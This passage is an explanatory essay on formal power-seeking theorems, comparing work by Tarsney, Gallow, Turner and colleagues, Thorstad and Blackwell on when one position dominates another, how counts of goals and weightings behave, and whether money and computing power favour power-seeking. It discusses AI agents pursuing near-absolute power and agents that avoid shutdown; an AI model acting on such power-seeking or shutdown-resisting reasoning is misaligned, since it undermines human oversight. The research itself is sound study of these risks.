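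For example, compare the agent that can raise any of three outcomes to a chance of 0.8 with one that can raise any of them only to 0.6, leaving 0.2 for each of the others. The stronger agent's lead on any goal is

0.1 × (best − middle) + 0.1 × (best − worst),

where the three terms are the goal's scores for the three outcomes. That is never less than a tenth of the gap between the best score and the worst.

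The guarantee for the two menus is much more fragile. Suppose that reading the longer menu lowers an agent's score by 0.01, whatever its goal. Every agent then scores 0.99 from the longer menu. An agent that wants only z scores 0 from the shorter menu, and an agent that wants only x or only y scores 1. The shorter menu therefore ranks higher whenever the goal of getting z has less than 0.01 of the weight. If the reduction is c, the break-even weight is c, so any reduction above zero makes a reversal possible.

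A reversal this small happens only under an extreme weighting. When scores are spread evenly, the longer menu averages 3/4 before the cost and the shorter one averages 2/3, so the longer menu is better as long as the cost is below 1/12, or about 0.083.

When the smaller set lies strictly inside the larger, a small penalty has less effect. Even after a penalty of 0.01, the agent that can reach 0.8 still outscores the agent that can reach 0.6 on every goal whose best and worst scores are more than 0.1 apart. The ranking can reverse only on goals that score all outcomes nearly the same. For example, if a goal scores two outcomes at 0.55 and one at 0.50, the stronger agent gains 0.005 but loses 0.01 to the penalty.

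### Two single acts

Gallow proves a result that at first looks like the opposite of Tarsney's. For any two acts whose expected consequences differ, infinitely many possible desires make the first act more rational, and infinitely many make the second more rational. If the acts lead to different probabilities, some group of outcomes is more likely after one act than after the other. A goal that gives every outcome in that group one score and every other outcome a lower score favours the act that makes the group more likely. That act's advantage in expected score is the difference between the two scores times the difference in probability. For example, if one act gives x a chance of 0.51 and y a chance of 0.49, while the other gives each a chance of 0.5, an agent that wants x should take the first act and an agent that wants y should take the second.

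The two results are consistent because a position with only one act offers a single lottery, and a set of one lottery contains another position's set only if the two are identical. A position can therefore dominate a different one only if it gives the agent a choice.

In another of Gallow's examples, an agent can either bring about any outcome it likes for certain or take an uncertain act that might lead to any of them. For each certain act, some goal favours the uncertain one, but no goal favours the uncertain act over all the certain ones, because the agent can always choose the act that guarantees its favourite outcome. A position with all the certain acts to choose from therefore dominates a position with only the uncertain one.

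That changes if the description of an outcome includes the act that led to it, as Gallow thinks it does in real decisions. For example, someone who prefers not to know the future may want to get x by surprise. Gallow proves that in such decisions every act is uniquely best for infinitely many desires, such as those that score everything following from that act at 1 and everything else at 0. No position would then exactly dominate another that the agent reaches by a different act. Tarsney defends his idealisation by comparing it to the theory of infinitely repeated games, which helps us understand real games although no real game is infinite.

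### The same condition in statistics

Statisticians reached the containment condition about seventy years earlier, when comparing sources of evidence. Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, credits the idea to Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman. An experiment here is anything whose result depends on which of several states of the world is true. A person sees the result, then acts, and has some expected loss in each state. A first experiment is more informative than a second if, whatever actions are available, every combination of expected losses attainable with the second is also attainable with the first. Blackwell proved that this holds whenever the first experiment does at least as well as the second in every decision, and his proof also uses planes that touch the edge of a set.

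Blackwell connected this to a condition that doesn't involve decisions. One experiment is better than another for every decision if a person who had its result could imitate the other by adding random noise. In 1951 he proved the converse for two states of the world. *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) gave a new proof of the general equivalence and removed an earlier restriction to experiments with finitely many outcomes.

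*Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022), a textbook, illustrates the noise condition with a signal that points to the true one of two states with probability 3/4. Two independent readings are more informative than one, because a person with two can ignore the second. But if the states are equally likely and the person only has to guess which is true, the guess is right with probability 3/4 with or without the second reading. The second reading helps if a correct guess scores 1, a wrong guess scores 0, and the person can decline to guess for a sure 0.8. With one reading, declining is always better. Two readings agree with probability 5/8, and a guess is then right with probability 0.9, so the average score rises from 0.80 to about 0.86.

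Tarsney applies the same reasoning to agents that seek information. Free information never shrinks an agent's option set, because the agent can ignore it, so having any source of evidence dominates having none. This reasoning doesn't show which of two sources is better.

Suppose half of a factory's machines have a fault. A sensitive test flags 90% of the faulty machines and 40% of the others. A strict test flags 60% of the faulty machines and 10% of the others. A machine has a 69% chance of being faulty if the sensitive test flags it and a 14% chance if it doesn't. For the strict test, the chances are 86% and 31%.

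When there are two states and each test gives a yes-or-no result, Blackwell shows that one test is more informative than another only if its results can leave you at least as sure of each state as the other test's can. The sensitive test gives stronger evidence that a machine is sound, and the strict test gives stronger evidence that it is faulty, so neither is more informative. An inspector who must be more than 80% sure of a fault will never scrap a machine because of the sensitive test, and one who must be more than 80% sure that a machine is sound will never approve it because of the strict test.

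Sometimes one source is better under every weighting. In Blackwell's example, a statistician knows how common two traits are and wants to find out whether they are linked. Suppose 10% of people are left-handed and 30% are short-sighted. If the traits are independent, 3% of people have both, and the only alternative the statistician considers is 6%. The statistician can sample people who have one of the traits, or people who lack it, and then check for the other trait. The table starts from even odds that the traits are linked.

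| Group sampled | Chance of a link if the person has the other trait | Chance of a link if the person lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Left-handed | 0.67 | 0.36 |
| Short-sighted | 0.67 | 0.47 |
| Not short-sighted | 0.36 | 0.51 |
| Not left-handed | 0.47 | 0.51 |

Sampling left-handed people, the rarest of the four groups, is the most informative, and sampling people who aren't left-handed is the least. The other two options can't be ranked against each other, because sampling short-sighted people can give stronger evidence for a link and sampling people who aren't short-sighted can give stronger evidence against one.

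In *Algebraic Properties of Blackwell's Order and A Cardinal Measure of Informativeness*, Kosenko (2021) calls Blackwell's ranking "very partial" because it leaves most pairs of experiments unranked. Kosenko proposes to complete it by measuring how far each experiment is from one that reveals the truth. With two states and two results, that distance is the sum of the two error rates, which is 0.5 for both of the factory's tests, so they tie. In this simple case, the measure ranks tests exactly as they would be ranked by an inspector who thought a fault was as likely as not and considered both kinds of mistake equally bad. Completing the ranking this way therefore introduces a weighting, although Kosenko presents the measure as independent of any particular decision.

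Another way to rank more pairs is to leave some decisions out of the comparison. Blackwell noticed that with three states even a tiny change can undo a ranking. Suppose a gauge sounds an alarm with probability 0 when pressure is low, 0.5 when it is medium and 1 when it is high. It is more informative than a poor gauge with probabilities 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, because adding noise to the good gauge's signal reproduces the poor gauge's. If the poor gauge's middle probability is 0.51, the ranking no longer holds, because someone betting at suitable odds on whether the pressure is medium can make a very small gain from the poor gauge and none from the good one.

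Cheng and Kim (2024), in *On the Monotonicity of Information Measures*, study the statistician Erich Lehmann's ordering, which compares experiments only on monotone decisions, where higher actions are worth more in higher states. Deciding how far to open a safety valve is a monotone decision, but betting on medium pressure isn't. The good gauge is again more informative than the poor one under the definition they use, with either 0.51 or 0.5.

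### Do symmetric weightings rank the rest?

The matching step for comparisons of power is to restrict the weightings. A *symmetric weighting* stays the same when the names of the outcomes are swapped, so it favours no outcome. Requiring symmetry rules out the weighting that made Turner's end state the most powerful position, because that weighting gave all the credit to one named outcome.

If we assume a symmetric weighting, we can rank many pairs of menus that we can't rank by containment alone. For example, a menu of x, y and z doesn't contain a menu of v and w, but it does if we rename v as x and w as y. Because the weighting is symmetric, this renaming doesn't change the smaller menu's average best score, so the larger menu can't rank lower. Tarsney defines two of his four power relations by allowing such renaming.

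| The more powerful position's option set | Which position an agent with unknown goals chooses | Average best score |
|---|---|---|
| Contains the other set and more | More likely the more powerful | Never lower, under any weighting |
| Contains the other strictly inside it | Almost certainly the more powerful | Higher, unless all the weight is on indifference |
| Contains a renamed copy of the other and more | At least as likely the more powerful | Never lower, under a symmetric weighting |
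| Contains a renamed copy strictly inside it | More likely the more powerful | Higher, under a symmetric weighting, with the same exception |

The middle column gives Tarsney's results for an agent whose goals come from a symmetric distribution that covers every region of goals and gives no weight to complete indifference. The last column follows from the same reasoning about best scores.

Under the third relation, as in the choice between college and trade school, a position with a higher average score isn't always more likely to be chosen. In Tarsney's example, going up gives outcomes 1, 2 and 3 chances of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Going down offers a choice between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Swapping outcomes 1 and 2 turns the upper lottery into one of the lower two, so going down gives more power in this sense. But every agent that prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2 goes up and every agent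 with the opposite preference goes down, so the two choices are equally likely when the distribution of goals is symmetric. Going down still has the higher average score, because agents who go down gain d/3 by doing so and agents who go up gain only d/6, where d is the difference between the two outcomes' scores.

Under the fourth relation, the more powerful position is more likely to be chosen, but this isn't guaranteed. Suppose one position gives x a chance of 0.6 and y and z 0.2 each, and lets the agent move 0.1 of the probability from any outcome to any other. A second position gives z a fixed chance of 0.6 and x and y 0.2 each. An agent that wants only z scores 0.3 from the first position and 0.6 from the second. But the first position has the higher average score under every symmetric weighting, by a tenth of the average gap between the scores of the best and worst outcomes.

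### Ruling out the worst or chasing the best

Some pairs of positions stay unranked even when no outcome is favoured. Tarsney proves this for any number of outcomes from three up, using two positions. With three outcomes, an agent with a *veto* can rule out one, leaving each of the other two with a probability of 1/2. An agent with a *boost* can raise the probability of one outcome to 3/5, leaving the other two at 1/5 each.

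Neither option set contains the other, because the veto can't make any outcome likelier than 1/2 and the boost can't make any outcome less likely than 1/5. This stays true however the outcomes are renamed, because the veto can rule out any outcome and the boost can raise any outcome, so renaming leaves both sets unchanged.

Tarsney distinguishes easy-to-please agents, which find most outcomes nearly as good as possible, from hard-to-please agents, which find most outcomes nearly as bad as possible. Here the easy-to-please agent scores two outcomes at 1 and one at 0, and the hard-to-please agent scores one at 1 and two at 0.

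| Agent | Best score with the veto | Best score with the boost |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please | 1 | 4/5 |
| Hard to please | 1/2 | 3/5 |

The veto leads by 1/5 for easy-to-please agents and trails by 1/10 for hard-to-please ones. If easy-to-please agents have a share e of the weight, the positions tie when

e/5 = (1 − e)/10,

so e = 1/3. To keep the weighting symmetric, each kind's share has to be split equally among the three outcomes, so that no outcome is the disliked one, or the desired one, more often than another. The ranking still reverses at 1/3.

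Most agents would choose the veto only if more than half of them are easy to please, but the veto can have the higher average score when the share is smaller. At a share of 0.4, the veto averages 0.70 and the boost 0.68, but 60% of agents would choose the boost.

Suppose a goal between these two extremes gives the worst outcome a score of 0, the best 1 and the middle one m. The veto gives (1 + m)/2 and the boost gives (3 + m)/5, so the veto is better when m is above 1/3. On the even spread, the middle score is equally likely to fall anywhere between the other two, so the veto is better for two thirds of goals. The veto's average score on that spread is 0.625, against 0.600 for the boost.

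Tarsney's two weightings violate one of his assumptions because they give almost every possible goal no weight. He replies that weightings that satisfy the assumption can be made as close to these two as one likes. For instance, with 99% of the weight on hard-to-please agents and 1% on the even spread, the boost still leads by about 0.099.

With n outcomes, the veto makes every outcome it hasn't ruled out equally likely, while the boost gives one outcome a probability of 3/(n + 2) and each of the others 1/(n + 2). The easy-to-please agent dislikes only one outcome, and the hard-to-please agent wants only one. The same steps give a break-even share of (2n − 5)/(3n − 6).

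| Number of outcomes | Easy-to-please share at which the veto and boost tie |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 0.63 |
| 100 | 0.66 |

One could still measure power with a single number. Tarsney considers averaging the highest chance that the agent can give to each possible group of outcomes. With three outcomes, the veto scores about 0.69 and the boost 0.65. The veto therefore ranks first for everyone, including a population of hard-to-please agents who would all choose the boost. This happens because the average gives groups of two outcomes as much weight as single outcomes, which amounts to assuming that half the agents are easy to please.

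A position with enough control can dominate both the veto and the boost. Suppose there are four outcomes and the agent can narrow them down to any two, each with a chance of 1/2. By choosing at random which two to keep, it can give three outcomes a chance of 1/3 each, as the veto does, or give one outcome 1/2 and the rest 1/6 each, as the boost does.

### Near-absolute power

Absolute power, in Tarsney's sense, is the ability to bring about any outcome with probability 1. Its option set contains every lottery, so no weighting ranks another position above it. But some agents gain nothing from it. The easy-to-please agent with a veto already scores 1, because it can always avoid the only outcome it dislikes. An agent that can't make any group of outcomes certain has an option set strictly inside the full one, and it gains from absolute power unless it is indifferent among all outcomes.

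Nobody is likely to have absolute power. Tarsney thinks it is arguably impossible if we describe outcomes finely enough. For example, someone who has seized control of everything can't then bring about a life in which they never tried to seize it. His claim about real agents therefore concerns near-absolute power, the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near-certainty. The claim depends on continuity, meaning that a small change in an option set changes its best score only slightly.

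Suppose a position lets an agent raise the probability of any one of three outcomes to 0.98, leaving 0.01 for each of the others. This near-absolute power dominates the boost but not the veto. An easy-to-please agent scores 0.99 with near-absolute power and 1 with the veto, while a hard-to-please agent scores 0.98 with near-absolute power and 1/2 with the veto. The veto therefore ranks higher only if easy-to-please agents have more than about 0.98 of the weight. The threshold was 1/3 when the veto was compared with the boost.

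According to Tarsney, an agent should try to reach such a position only if it has a good chance of success and wouldn't lose too much by trying, given what it can expect otherwise. If a failed attempt scores 0, a hard-to-please agent with a veto should try for near-absolute power when its chance of success is above 0.5/0.98, or about 0.51. If it instead starts with only a 0.1 chance of its favourite outcome, the threshold falls to about 0.10. An easy-to-please agent with a veto should never try.

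Given these conditions, Tarsney expects near-absolute power to tempt most AI agents that have superhuman abilities and a real chance of getting it, even though so many ordinary positions have no ranking. In a world with many competing parties, like the present one, even the most powerful can't hope for anything close to absolute power. Seeking power there usually carries great risks and rules out some attractive outcomes, such as a quiet private life. He thinks the general usefulness of power may then be little help in predicting how AI agents will behave.

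An agent might also dislike seeking power in itself. Tarsney grants that this would remove any guarantee, since a strong enough aversion could outweigh any gain. He suspects that the weaker claims about likelihood would still hold, because an aversion to seeking power is no more likely than an attraction to it, as far as someone who knows nothing about the agent's goals can tell. He leaves open whether real AI systems' goals are anything like random. If developers could reliably train their systems to dislike seeking power, a forecast of the systems' behaviour would have to put extra weight on outcomes in which they hadn't sought it, and the symmetry between aversion and attraction would no longer apply.

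## How large a share of goals and weightings reverses a verdict?

A forecaster who knows something about an agent's goals can't simply assume a symmetric weighting, but can still measure how easily a ranking reverses. One measure is the share of goals for which the lower-ranked position is better. Another is the share of weightings that put that position first. For the same two positions, the second share can be less than a hundredth of the first.

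### Counting goals

Suppose one position lets an agent settle on any of m outcomes, and a rival position offers n different ones. If all the scores are independent and have the same distribution, the highest of the m + n scores is equally likely to belong to any of the outcomes. The first position is therefore better for a share

m/(m + n)

of goals. One option beats two for a third of goals, and beats ten for an eleventh. The scores don't have to be spread evenly, or even be independent. The formula holds whenever swapping the names of the outcomes leaves the distribution of goals unchanged and no two outcomes tie.

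This is also the chance of a reversal when all the weight is on one randomly chosen goal. Dividing the weight among several goals makes reversals rarer, because a goal that favours the smaller position usually shares the weight with others that don't. For one option against two on the even spread, the chance is 1/3 with a single goal, 4/15 with two independent goals weighted equally, and about 8% with ten.

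### Counting weightings

The other count starts from a fixed list of k goals and considers every way of dividing the weight among them. Take the specialised tool that gives more power only when its own task has more than 5/9 of the weight. With three goals, each weighting is a point in a triangle whose corners put all the weight on one goal. The weightings that favour the specialised tool form a smaller triangle at one corner, with sides 4/9 as long. It covers (4/9)², or about 20%, of the area. With k goals the share is

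(4/9)^(k − 1),

and for a break-even weight t it is (1 − t)^(k − 1). The table compares this with the share of single goals that favour the tool, which is always one in k.

| Number of goals | Goals that favour the tool | Weightings that do, if break-even is 1/3 | If 5/9 | If 5/6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% | 44% | 17% |
| 3 | 33% | 44% | 20% | 2.8% |
| 5 | 20% | 20% | 3.9% | 0.08% |
| 10 | 10% | 2.6% | 0.07% | 0.00001% |

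The shares of weightings fall quickly because a long list of goals leaves few ways to give one of them most of the weight.

The 0.07% figure assumes that equal areas of the space of weightings are equally likely. Suppose instead that each forecaster gives 0.9 of the weight to one of ten goals and divides the rest equally among the other nine. If forecasters pick each goal equally often, the specialised tool ranks first for 10% of them.

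This count also depends on how the goals are listed. If the task that suits the tool is split into a morning job and an afternoon job, the tool fits two goals out of three. Nobody has chosen a weighting yet, so the two jobs don't have to divide an existing weight between them, and the share of weightings that favour the tool rises from 44% to 69%.

### The vote over an orbit

Turner and colleagues count weightings within one *orbit* at a time, rather than all weightings at once. An orbit is every weighting you can get from a starting one by swapping which outcomes get which scores. They prove that if position A's options include a renamed copy of position B's, then in every orbit, at least as many weightings give A more POWER than B as give B more than A.

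The goal that made the dead end the most powerful position scores that state 1 and the other seven states 0, so its orbit has eight goals, one for each state that could get the top score. The right-hand state, from which the agent can settle in either of two states, has more POWER than the dead end under the two goals that give one of those states the top score. The dead end has more under the one goal that gives it the top score. Under the other five goals, both have zero POWER.

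The larger position has more POWER under at least as many weightings as the end state does. If the end state has more POWER under some weighting, swapping the scores of the end state and the right-hand state reverses the ranking, because the right-hand state now has the high score and the end state has a score that an agent on the right could already have had. Different weightings stay different after the swap, so each weighting that favors the end state is matched with its own weighting that favors the right-hand state.

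One swap matches each member of the orbit that ranks the smaller position higher with only one that ranks the larger position higher, so the guarantee is that at least half of the orbit ranks the larger position at least as high. In the example, seven of the eight members do so, but only two rank the right-hand state strictly higher, and the other five are ties.

The vote is sometimes a draw. In the left-hand room, the agent can stay in one inner state but can visit the other only on alternate steps. The state where it can stay has more POWER than the right-hand state when either inner state on the left gets the top score, and less when either inner state on the right does. The vote is therefore tied at two each, although the right-hand state has more POWER on the even spread at every discount rate.

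A symmetric weighting is the only member of its orbit, so "at least half" of the orbit means all of it. This is why renaming was enough to settle comparisons under such weightings.

Turner and colleagues add that separate majorities can't always be combined. A majority of weightings may rank the end state below the left-hand state, and a majority may rank the left-hand state below the right-hand one, without the same weightings doing both. In the orbit of eight, no weighting ranks the three positions strictly in that order.

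They also point out that calling the winning side "most" of the orbit counts every goal in it equally, although designers may be more likely to specify some goals than others. They add that designers usually try to specify a good goal, but that goals without bad incentives to seek power may still be hard to specify.

### From half to n to one

Turner and colleagues left open whether a position with a million times as many outcomes wins by more than a bare majority. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, showed that it does. If the larger set of options contains n renamed copies of the smaller one, and the copies don't interfere with one another, then for each goal that favors the smaller set, a separate group of n goals favors the larger set. Leaving out goals that favor neither set, the larger set therefore wins by at least n to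 one.

They illustrate this with a version of Pac-Man that has three possible endings: a ghost kills him at once, or he survives to eat a cherry or an apple. Scores of 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these endings in six ways. Two of them make immediate death the best ending and four make one of the fruits best, so twice as many goals favor survival. If a surviving player had a thousand lasting outcomes available, at most one goal in 1,001 would make immediate death best, assuming no ties. Immediate death could still have the higher average score if the one goal favoring it had about a third of the weight, because an average reflects how far ahead it is under that goal, while a count of goals does not.

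The guaranteed ratio can be lower than the true ratio. For example, three outcomes contain only one non-overlapping copy of a set of two, so the guaranteed ratio is one to one, while the formula for single goals gives three to two.

The larger ratios don't depend on the agent choosing perfectly. The appendix to *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* repeats the Pac-Man count for an agent that seeks the lowest score and for one that picks better endings more often but doesn't always pick the best. Survival wins four to two for both agents. A third agent picks at random among the endings that score at least 3. It always avoids the ghost in two of the six cases and is equally likely to pick the ghost or a fruit in the other four, so survival wins two to none, with four ties.

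Swapping the scores can redirect all of these agents from the smaller set of outcomes to the larger one. Turner and Tadepalli call such decision-makers *retargetable*. An agent that makes the same move whatever its goal is not retargetable, and neither is one that cannot reach the larger set. Their example of the second kind is DQN, an early method for training game-playing agents, which never learned to leave the first room of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, so no change in the reward could send it to another room.

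The result also requires the swapped goals to be among the goals under consideration. If a list contains a goal that favours the smaller set but none of its swapped versions, the theorem does not apply to that list.

### What counts as one outcome

In Montezuma's Revenge, too, these ratios depend heavily on how the outcomes are described. If a goal can give any score to any final screen, leaving the first room beats staying by a very large ratio, because far more final screens are possible outside it. Turner and Tadepalli also consider goals that depend only on how many keys, swords, torches and amulets the player holds at the end. A player who stays in the first room can finish with a key or with nothing. A player who leaves can finish with only a sword, only a torch or only an amulet, and the guaranteed ratio is three to one.

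How the goals are described can even change which choice most of them favour. Turner and Tadepalli imagine that the player has five possible first moves and will die unless they start by climbing down a ladder. If goals are defined over the moves themselves, four fifths of goals favour a move that kills the player. If they are defined over the screens that the player can reach later, most favour climbing down.

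Splitting an outcome has the same kind of effect on the average. Suppose one traveller can go to a beach or a mountain, and another can go to any of three cities. If each option's score is drawn independently from the even spread, the first traveller's average best score is 2/3 and the second's is 3/4. If the beach is instead counted as ten stretches of sand, each scored independently, the first traveller has eleven options and an average best score of 11/12, even though neither traveller can go anywhere new. The first traveller then has the better position for 11/14 of goals, up from 2/5.

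As with the flocks of sheep in Dreamland, the first traveller's extra options matter only for goals under which those options differ in value. Suppose this is true of a share q of goals. The first traveller has the better position for most goals when q is above 7/27, or about 0.26, but has the higher average only when q is above 1/3. At q = 0.3, the first traveller has the better position for 52% of goals, while the second has the higher average, 0.750 against 0.742.

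Splitting every outcome equally changes the comparison less. If each of the five destinations is split into ten, the first traveller's position is still better for 2/5 of goals. The averages become 0.952 and 0.968, so their order stays the same and the gap shrinks from 0.083 to 0.015. The verdict can change when one position's outcomes are described in more detail than the other's.

### The average and the majority

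The choice between college and trade school, described earlier, had the same split without any change in the description. Turner wrote *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence* after Rohin Shah and Vanessa Kosoy pointed out a problem with how he had interpreted an early theorem. Shah suggested the college example, and Turner concluded from it that no theorem could show that agents always head for the most powerful states, because some of those states are too far out of the way.

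An appendix by Turner and colleagues gives the same figures without the story. One position has a POWER of 3/4 and the other 2/3, but moving to the more powerful one is better for only 1/3 of goals. They say this happens because POWER reflects the mean of the best reachable scores, while the chance that a move is best behaves more like a median.

This happens because the leads differ in size. The more powerful position offers one lasting outcome that the other lacks. That outcome is the best of the three for a third of goals, and for those goals its score averages 3/4 while the best alternative averages 1/2. A lead of 1/4 on a third of goals gives 1/12, which is the whole gap between 3/4 and 2/3. For the other two thirds, the direct route is better only because it saves a step, which matters little to a patient agent. The delay would have to lower the score by 1/8 for each of these goals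 before the averages were equal.

When the agent is fully patient, every weighting in every orbit gives the position with three outcomes at least as much POWER as the other, because its options include the other's. Yet most agents take the other route, so having more POWER under most weightings doesn't mean that most agents will choose a position. Tarsney's veto and boost, compared earlier, can make the average and the majority disagree in the same way, even though no position there is out of the way.

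The gap between the two measures is limited in Turner's setting. A commenter on his post explains that, on the even spread, a set of paths that contributes 2K times as much POWER as another must be the best choice at least K times as often. The factor of two allows for the possibility that one set is best mainly for goals with high scores and the other mainly for goals with low ones.

The right measure depends on the question. A forecaster predicting what an agent will do should count goals, weighted by how likely they are, since the agent will pick the better position for its goal whether the lead is 0.01 or 0.5. Someone who must pick a position before learning their own goal should use the average value across goals, since a large gain on a few goals can outweigh small losses on many.

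### Does the count say anything about real agents?

Even the right count may not support a forecast if the goals in it could never have arisen. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) considers two ways to connect an orbit to an agent's behaviour. The first is that the orbit describes how a particular agent will act. But an agent acts on its own goal, or on its own uncertainty about the goal, and not on the swapped versions. The second is that the agent could easily have ended up with one of the swapped goals if its designers or its training had been slightly different. Thorstad objects that this assumes designers have little influence over which goal an agent gets. A forecast should be based on the choices designers are likely to make.

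Thorstad develops this in his later paper with an agent that wants to be shut down. Its goal, described earlier, scores the end state 3 and the inner states of the two rooms 2 or 1. A fully patient agent would find the end state strictly best under only 321 of the 1,680 distinct ways to assign those scores, or about 19%. Thorstad argues that the model doesn't describe how agents acquire goals, so it can't show that the other 81% were ever likely, or that the agent is lucky to want shutdown.

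Thorstad gives the example of a person who could help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her. Three quarters of the ways to rearrange that person's scores for these options favour a crime, and adding more possible crimes would raise the fraction. Thorstad says this does little to raise the chance that he would have become a criminal. He thinks the same may be true of an intelligent system that is decent, though imperfect, at learning values.

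Turner and Tadepalli give the most direct answer to the charge that swapped goals are irrelevant, although their work predates Thorstad's paper. In their version, the swaps apply to what designers put into a training method, not to the values of a finished agent. A useful training method has to be able to teach many different tasks. If it can teach an agent to reach any of a thousand outcomes, the swapped goals are ones it could produce. They speculate that different rewards would give advanced agents different internal goals, and that most settings would then lead to power-seeking.

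Thorstad answers that this speculation goes well beyond what Turner and Tadepalli proved and needs its own argument. It also leaves open which rewards designers will choose. The fact that a method could produce a murderer is no evidence that anyone will use it that way, just as a car's ability to turn left at every junction doesn't show where its driver will go. In terms of their condition, the dispute is over which swapped goals belong on the list.

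The count may still be useful as a guess about what happens when designers fail. Suppose they give the agent the intended shutdown goal with probability s, and otherwise it gets a random rearrangement of the scores. The chance that shutdown isn't strictly best is then about 0.81 × (1 − s), where 0.81 comes from the orbit and s has to be estimated from evidence about designers. If designers succeed nine times in ten, that chance is about 8%.

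That calculation assumes drastic failures. The result is different if training gets each score only slightly wrong. The end state scores 3 and its nearest rivals score 2, so it stays best as long as every score is off by less than 0.5. With errors that small, the agent would always prefer shutdown, even though most of the orbit favours something else.

Both kinds of error occur. Thorstad describes an agent that learned to open chests with keys and came to value the keys for themselves. When keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests, which is close to swapping the two scores. He expects such errors to become rarer as systems train on a wider range of situations, and he says the known examples mostly involve very simple systems. If he is right, even a failed attempt to specify the shutdown goal would usually leave shutdown ranked first, and 0.81 would be much too high an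 estimate of the damage.

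## How often do reversals arise for money and computing power?

The counts over orbits treat outcomes as interchangeable labels. They leave out that an owner can spend, sell, store or discard money and computing power. Whether a reversal is possible depends largely on how well each of these options works.

### More or less of the same resource

If one agent has $1,000 and another has $400, and they are otherwise alike, the richer agent can throw away $600 and then do anything the poorer one can. Economists call this free disposal. The richer agent's option set therefore contains the poorer agent's, so the richer position dominates and no weighting of goals reverses the ranking.

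The richer agent may still gain nothing. If its goal is to buy a $5 carton of milk, both agents score 1. Tarsney goes further for what he calls all-purpose resources, naming money, energy and computing power. More of such a resource might raise an agent's chance of success at any goal it chooses, which would make it more powerful on every goal except those for which all outcomes are equally good. He admits that this involves "quite a bit of idealization". One reason, as with the milk, is that more money can't raise an agent's chance of an outcome it can already get for certain.

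Free disposal can also fail because a surplus may cost money to keep. Suppose a firm owns more servers than its competitor and must pay rent on the extra space whether it uses them or not. The extra servers add 0.2 to its score on goals that need them, and the rent takes 0.02 off its score on every goal. The larger firm then leads by 0.18 on goals that need the extra servers and trails by 0.02 on the rest, so it ranks lower if the goals that need them have less than 0.1 of the total weight.

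A surplus may attract rivals. Suppose thieves on a train ignore a traveller with a little cash, but have a 0.1 chance of taking everything from one with a lot. The traveller with a lot scores 0.9 on all goals, while the traveller with a little scores 1 on cheap goals and 0.4 on expensive ones. Carrying more cash is then the weaker position if expensive goals have less than 1/6 of the weight. Throwing the surplus out of the window would help only if the thieves saw it happen.

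The comparison also has to hold other people's resources fixed. If everyone's money doubles and the supply of goods stays the same, prices will roughly double, and each person can buy about as much as before. Tarsney notes that when agents want different things and won't defer to each other, power must be at least partly rivalrous, because one agent can get its way only if the others lack the power to stop it. An agent whose computing power doubles while its rivals' grows tenfold has more computing power than before but may have less chance of outcompeting them.

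### Trying to get more

The most common drawback of a resource is what an agent must give up to get it. Gallow compares power with birthday candles, supposing that an agent gives up nothing to get either. Both would be useful to have, but nobody concludes that advanced AI systems will collect candles. He finds that an agent with randomly chosen desires has no bias towards pursuing resources.

In one-off decisions, Gallow finds a different bias, towards acts that leave less to chance. An act with a certain result gets the score of that one outcome, which may be very high or very low. An act that could lead to any of four outcomes gets an average of four scores, which is more likely to be near the middle. The certain act is therefore more often the best one available, and also more often the worst. Gallow's proof assumes that the scores of all outcomes are drawn independently from the same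 bell curve.

Suppose an agent can follow a routine with a guaranteed result or pursue one of two ventures, each with four equally likely results. On Gallow's assumptions, the routine is best for about 40% of goals and each venture for about 30%. He sees no reason to think acquiring resources generally leaves less to chance. He suspects that improving one's own technology or intelligence may leave more to chance, because the results are hard to foresee.

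Gallow also proves that in a one-off decision among n acts, an agent with randomly chosen desires has at least a 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ chance of choosing any given act. With three acts, each has at least a 25% chance, so none can have more than 50%. This holds even if one of the three is to acquire resources, however much money is on offer. With four acts, the minimum is 12.5% and the maximum is 62.5%.

These results depend on his view that the description of an outcome includes the act that led to it. On this view, taking money and then buying a house is a different outcome from being given the same house, and the two may have very different values under a random goal. If where the money came from matters little under most real goals, his bounds understate the appeal of resources.

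The one-off setting also leaves out most of what makes money useful, since its owner normally chooses what to buy after getting it. Gallow's bias towards acts that allow more choices later is more relevant here. Suppose an agent can take one outcome now, or earn some money and then choose among three others, and the scores are independent and evenly spread. If earning the money costs nothing, it is the better choice for 3/4 of goals. If it lowers the score on every goal by c, the share falls to

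3/4 − c + c⁴/4.

The share is 65% at a cost of 0.1 and about 50% at 0.25, where the average scores also tie.

How much a delay matters also depends on the goal. Gallow imagines an AI system whose strongest desire is to calculate digits of pi, and notes that it might prefer not to take time away from its calculations. The same delay would matter little to an agent that wants a large laboratory in ten years.

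### When a market removes reversals

Suppose one agent has $100,000 in cash and another has a machine that costs $100,000 to replace. If they could exchange cash for such a machine, or the machine for cash, instantly and without loss, the two positions would be equivalent for every goal that doesn't concern the machine's history. But a market can make it hard to buy the machine or hard to sell it, and the consequences differ.

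| | Owner can sell the machine at full cost | Owner can sell it only at a loss |
|---|---|---|
| **Cash buys the machine at once, at cost** | The positions tie on every goal | Cash never ranks lower |
| **Cash buys it late, at a premium, or not at all** | The machine never ranks lower | Either can rank higher |

A machine can rank higher than cash only if there is some obstacle to buying it, because an agent who can buy it immediately has every option that its owner has. Cash can rank higher only if there is some obstacle to selling the machine. A reversal requires both obstacles, so a bad resale price alone is not enough.

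Suppose the owner scores 1 on the machine's own task and r on all other goals, by selling the machine and spending the proceeds. The agent with cash scores 1 on the other goals and h on the machine's task, where h is below 1 if the machine is hard to get. The positions tie when the machine's task has a weight of

w = (1 − r)/((1 − h) + (1 − r)).

If scores rise in proportion to money, r is the share of the cost that the owner recovers. The average is the same if each goal has a fixed price and the prices are spread evenly between $0 and $100,000, because an owner who gets $38,000 for the machine can afford 38% of the goals.

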